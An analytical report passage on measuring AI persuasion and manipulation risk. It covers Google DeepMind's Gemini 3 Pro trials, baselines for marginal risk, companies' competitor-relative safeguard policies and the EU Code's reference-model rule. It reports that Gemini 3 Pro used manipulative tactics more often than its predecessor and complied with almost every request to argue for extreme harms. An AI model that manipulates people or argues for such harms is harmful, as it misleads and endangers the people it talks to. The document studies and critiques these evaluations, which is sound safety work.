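Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, recommend comparing a new AI system with whatever it replaces when the right answers are expensive to obtain, slow to obtain or unknowable. This reasoning applies better to manipulation, which has no set of correct answers to check against, than to factual beliefs.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) contains the clearest example of such a comparison in research on beliefs. The company recruited 610 people in the UK through Prolific. Of these, 421 talked to a model that was instructed to persuade them and given a set of manipulative techniques it could use, and 189 read flashcards arguing for or against a position. The researchers measured changes in opinion and whether people would sign a petition or donate to a cause.

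Gemini 3 Pro and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro both had significantly larger effects than the flashcards on most measures. The difference between the two models was not significant, and the company reported "no significant uplift versus prior models" in its summary table.

This result does not establish equivalence, because the company states no margin for the comparison between the models and the trial was too small to support a useful one. If the researchers split the 421 people evenly, each model had about 210. Suppose the older model changed the opinions of half its group. The 95% interval for the difference between the models would then extend almost 10 percentage points either side of the estimate. If the newer model changed the opinions of 60%, the trial would detect the difference only slightly more than half the time. Ruling out a 5-point increase with 90% power would take about 2,100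 people per model. The nine larger studies that Google DeepMind published in 2026 can't show whether the models differ, because the only model they tested on people was Gemini 3 Pro.

Another result in the same report suggests an increase. In automated tests, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, both when told to persuade and when told only to help someone decide. Google DeepMind saw no evidence that this made the model more effective at manipulating people, but a trial of this size could easily have missed such an effect.

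A model can also do more harm than its predecessor without being more persuasive, if it agrees to persuade people more often. If an old model agrees to 40% of requests to argue for something harmful and a new one agrees to 80%, the harm doubles even when each conversation is equally persuasive. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, tested whether recent models would argue for things like radicalisation and child sexual abuse. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had improved and almost always refused, but Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, and the researchers judged that Gemini had worsened. The outside testers in Google DeepMind's report used about 75,000 prompts on extremism and threats to democracy, and found few overtly harmful replies. The two sets of tests used different prompts and counted different things,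 so both results may be right.

Google DeepMind compared Gemini 3 Pro with Gemini 2.5 Pro and also with an "alert threshold", a level of manipulative ability that prompts closer examination. It reports that Gemini 3 Pro's results were not near the threshold. The report doesn't give a number for the threshold, so readers can't check how far below it the results were.

Thresholds can also change between generations. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached Google DeepMind's alert threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company then revised its framework to focus more on real-world harm, and Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the new threshold. The blogger Zvi objects to this change in *Gemini 3*, a review of the report. Google DeepMind considers the new threshold better calibrated and kept its safeguards in place. The revision may well have been an improvement,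 but because of it the two models' threshold results can't be compared. Testing the older model against the new threshold would have allowed a comparison.

### What later Gemini models are compared with

In July 2026, Google DeepMind's frontier safety page still listed only one full safety report, for Gemini 3 Pro. The model cards for later versions are shorter and often refer readers to earlier ones. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for its approach to evaluating content safety. The *Gemini 3.6 Flash* card refers to the *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card*, which refers to the Gemini 3 Flash card. In August 2026, the card for a group of Gemini 3.5 audio models (Google DeepMind, 2026) cited frontier safety tests of two other models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash.

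Reusing a method is good practice because it makes results easier to compare, but a company that reuses a result assumes that the new model behaves like the one it tested. This assumption is important because new models come out so often. These documents name six Gemini models released over about nine months, so a chain as long as the simulated ones could form in under two years.

The April version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a sensible rule for deciding when a new model version needs a full assessment. The company compares it with the last fully assessed version rather than just the previous release. Suppose a 5-point rise on a test counts as material and each release adds 2 points. The third release after a full assessment would qualify for another, because it scores 6 points higher than the last fully assessed version. No release would ever qualify if each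 were compared only with its immediate predecessor.

The rule has two weaknesses. After each full assessment, the starting point moves up to the newly assessed model. The first check also relies on measures such as model size and general capability scores, which may not change when a developer makes a chatbot more flattering or insistent.

### Measuring risk against rivals

Developers can also compare a model with other companies' models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes two baselines for assessing marginal risk. A "pre-AI" baseline is a world without modern AI systems, for instance one with only the technology of 2023. A "post-AI" baseline includes the riskiest models already available. The paper reports that developers' policies don't consistently specify which baseline they use. It also warns that with a post-AI baseline, each model can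 look only slightly riskier than what exists while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, examined this for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in London. Of the 13 companies and laboratories with published safety frameworks in October 2025, at least six referred to rivals' models, openly or by implication:

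| Company | What its policy said at the time |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic | It might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. |
| OpenAI | It could adjust its safeguards after confirming that a rival had released a dangerous system without comparable ones, if this didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk. It would stay more protective than the rival. |
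| Google DeepMind | It might reduce security for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security. |
| Meta | A model reached the critical level only if a catastrophe would not happen without that particular model. |
| Microsoft | It considered what a model added to existing tools, including models that anyone can download. |
| Amazon | It considered what a model added to public research and existing tools, such as search. |

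These policies deal mainly with extreme risks such as biological weapons, but the same reasoning could apply to a chatbot that misleads people. Anthropic argued that it would add little to the risk once a rival had released a dangerous model. OpenAI argued that such a release would limit how much its own safeguards could achieve. Safeguards also take time and money, and Williams and colleagues suspect that companies worry about falling behind, though this reason appears in none of the policies.

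Williams and colleagues reply that a company can rarely know enough to make this judgement. It has to establish that the rival's model is dangerous, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would add little risk. Companies find it hard to establish whether even their own models are dangerous. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model had passed one of the company's thresholds.

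Even with perfect information, the argument works only for some harms. A terrorist who already has one model that can help build a weapon may gain little from a second, provided he knows about the first, can switch to it easily, and gains nothing from using the two together. Other harms, such as those from bad health advice, depend on how many people receive the advice. If a rival's chatbot leaves its 10 million users believing a false claim about a vaccine, and a company lets its own chatbot do the same to 20 million users, the number of misled people rises from 10 million to 30 million. The rival's error doesn't reduce the harm from the company's own, so the argument fails for most effects on beliefs.

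Liability law provides a further objection. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who spends time at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine could argue that its precautions would have made no difference, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable anyway.

Williams and colleagues warn of risk creep, which they call the "boiling frog" problem, and of a race to the bottom, in which one careless company lowers its safeguards and the others quickly follow. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than such a rival slows the race, but the level of protection can still fall whenever the least careful company lowers its own.

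Google DeepMind's 2026 framework uses both kinds of baseline. It defines dangerous levels of misuse, including harmful manipulation, by comparison with a world without generative AI, so a model can meet the definition even if rival models are equally dangerous. But when Google DeepMind decides whether its safeguards are good enough, it may consider that another public model is equally capable and less well protected.

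### "Similarly safe or safer" models in the EU

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can voluntarily follow to comply with the AI Act, has a rule for comparing models. It applies to the most advanced models and focuses on four kinds of risk, including harmful manipulation. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer can skip some requirements if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". For example, the developer doesn't have to give independent evaluators free access to the model after release. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the developer also doesn't have to publish summaries of its safety framework and report for that model.

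To qualify, the new model must meet three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- It scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on tests of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk. The developer may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
- The developer knows of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that would materially raise the risk.

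A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of three models that Anthropic might train together. If the company shows that Opus, the largest, is safe and gives Sonnet similar safeguards, the speaker says, it shouldn't have to repeat everything for Sonnet.

The rule protects against creep better than the 510(k) procedure does. A reference model must normally have completed the full risk assessment itself, so a model that relied on an exemption apparently can't serve as the reference for the next one. The developer also needs detailed knowledge of the reference model. It is assumed to have this for its own models, but for a rival's model it would need all the information required for a full assessment, including the model's parameters. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete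 the steps it skipped.

The Code still lets models that were on the market before its publication serve as references without a full assessment, much as devices from before 1976 can start a 510(k) chain. The developer must have no reasonable grounds to think these models' risks are unacceptable, but that condition is easier to meet if nobody has assessed those risks. The terms "negligible" and "material" also don't specify the size of the margin.

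The second condition is especially hard to apply to beliefs. The Code calls for only lightweight tests at this stage, and those usually involve no human participants. Google DeepMind's automated tests, for example, count how often a model tries to manipulate a simulated user, but they can't measure whether it would succeed with a real user.

The Code exempts a model from its requirements for security against theft if the model is less capable than one that anyone can already download. This makes sense, because a thief would gain little from stealing it. But the baseline will rise as downloadable models improve.

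### Keeping one reference fixed

The most effective remedy is to include the same reference arm in every trial. A written briefing is the easiest reference to keep unchanged. An early version of the chatbot also works, if the developer keeps it available after retiring it. Either will gradually go out of date and become easier to match, so at least some of the quiz questions should be about facts that don't change. Search can't work as the reference because its results and the AI summaries above them keep changing.

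Comparing each model with a fixed reference also gives more precise estimates. With 340 people per group, the 95% interval for a direct comparison extends about 3 points either side of the estimate. If researchers instead add up five comparisons between successive models, the uncertainty accumulates, and the interval for the total extends about 6.7 points either side. They then couldn't rule out a loss of 5 points even if their best estimate was no change.

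The margin should be based on the original benefit rather than the latest comparator's. If each model only has to keep half of its predecessor's benefit, a benefit of 0.26 can fall to 0.13, then 0.065, then about 0.03. Requiring each model to keep half of the original benefit holds the minimum at 0.13.

Developers and regulators should also agree on a total allowance for the series. Suppose public health advisers would tolerate a loss of 2 points on the vaccine quiz over five generations. Divided equally, this would give each generation a margin of 0.4 points against its predecessor, and each trial would need about 52,500 people per group. Testing each generation against the fixed reference with the full margin of 2 points would need about 2,100 per group. A developer that can't keep a reference model running would therefore need trials 25 times as large to give the same protection.

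Finally, researchers should compare the current model with a placebo conversation at regular intervals. Comparisons with a fixed reference can't show whether the reference itself still has a benefit, which could disappear if, for instance, most people already know the facts in the briefing. The loss allowed per generation can determine how often to run the placebo comparison. If the margin against the previous model is 0.05 and the original benefit was 0.26, the total loss could reach 0.10 after two generations and 0.15 after three. Since 0.15 is more than half the benefit, researchers should run the placebo comparison before the third generation.

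A failed check casts doubt on every model that passed by comparison with that reference. The developer should then have a deadline for testing the versions still in use against something that does inform people. The EU Code similarly gives developers six months when a reference model loses its status.
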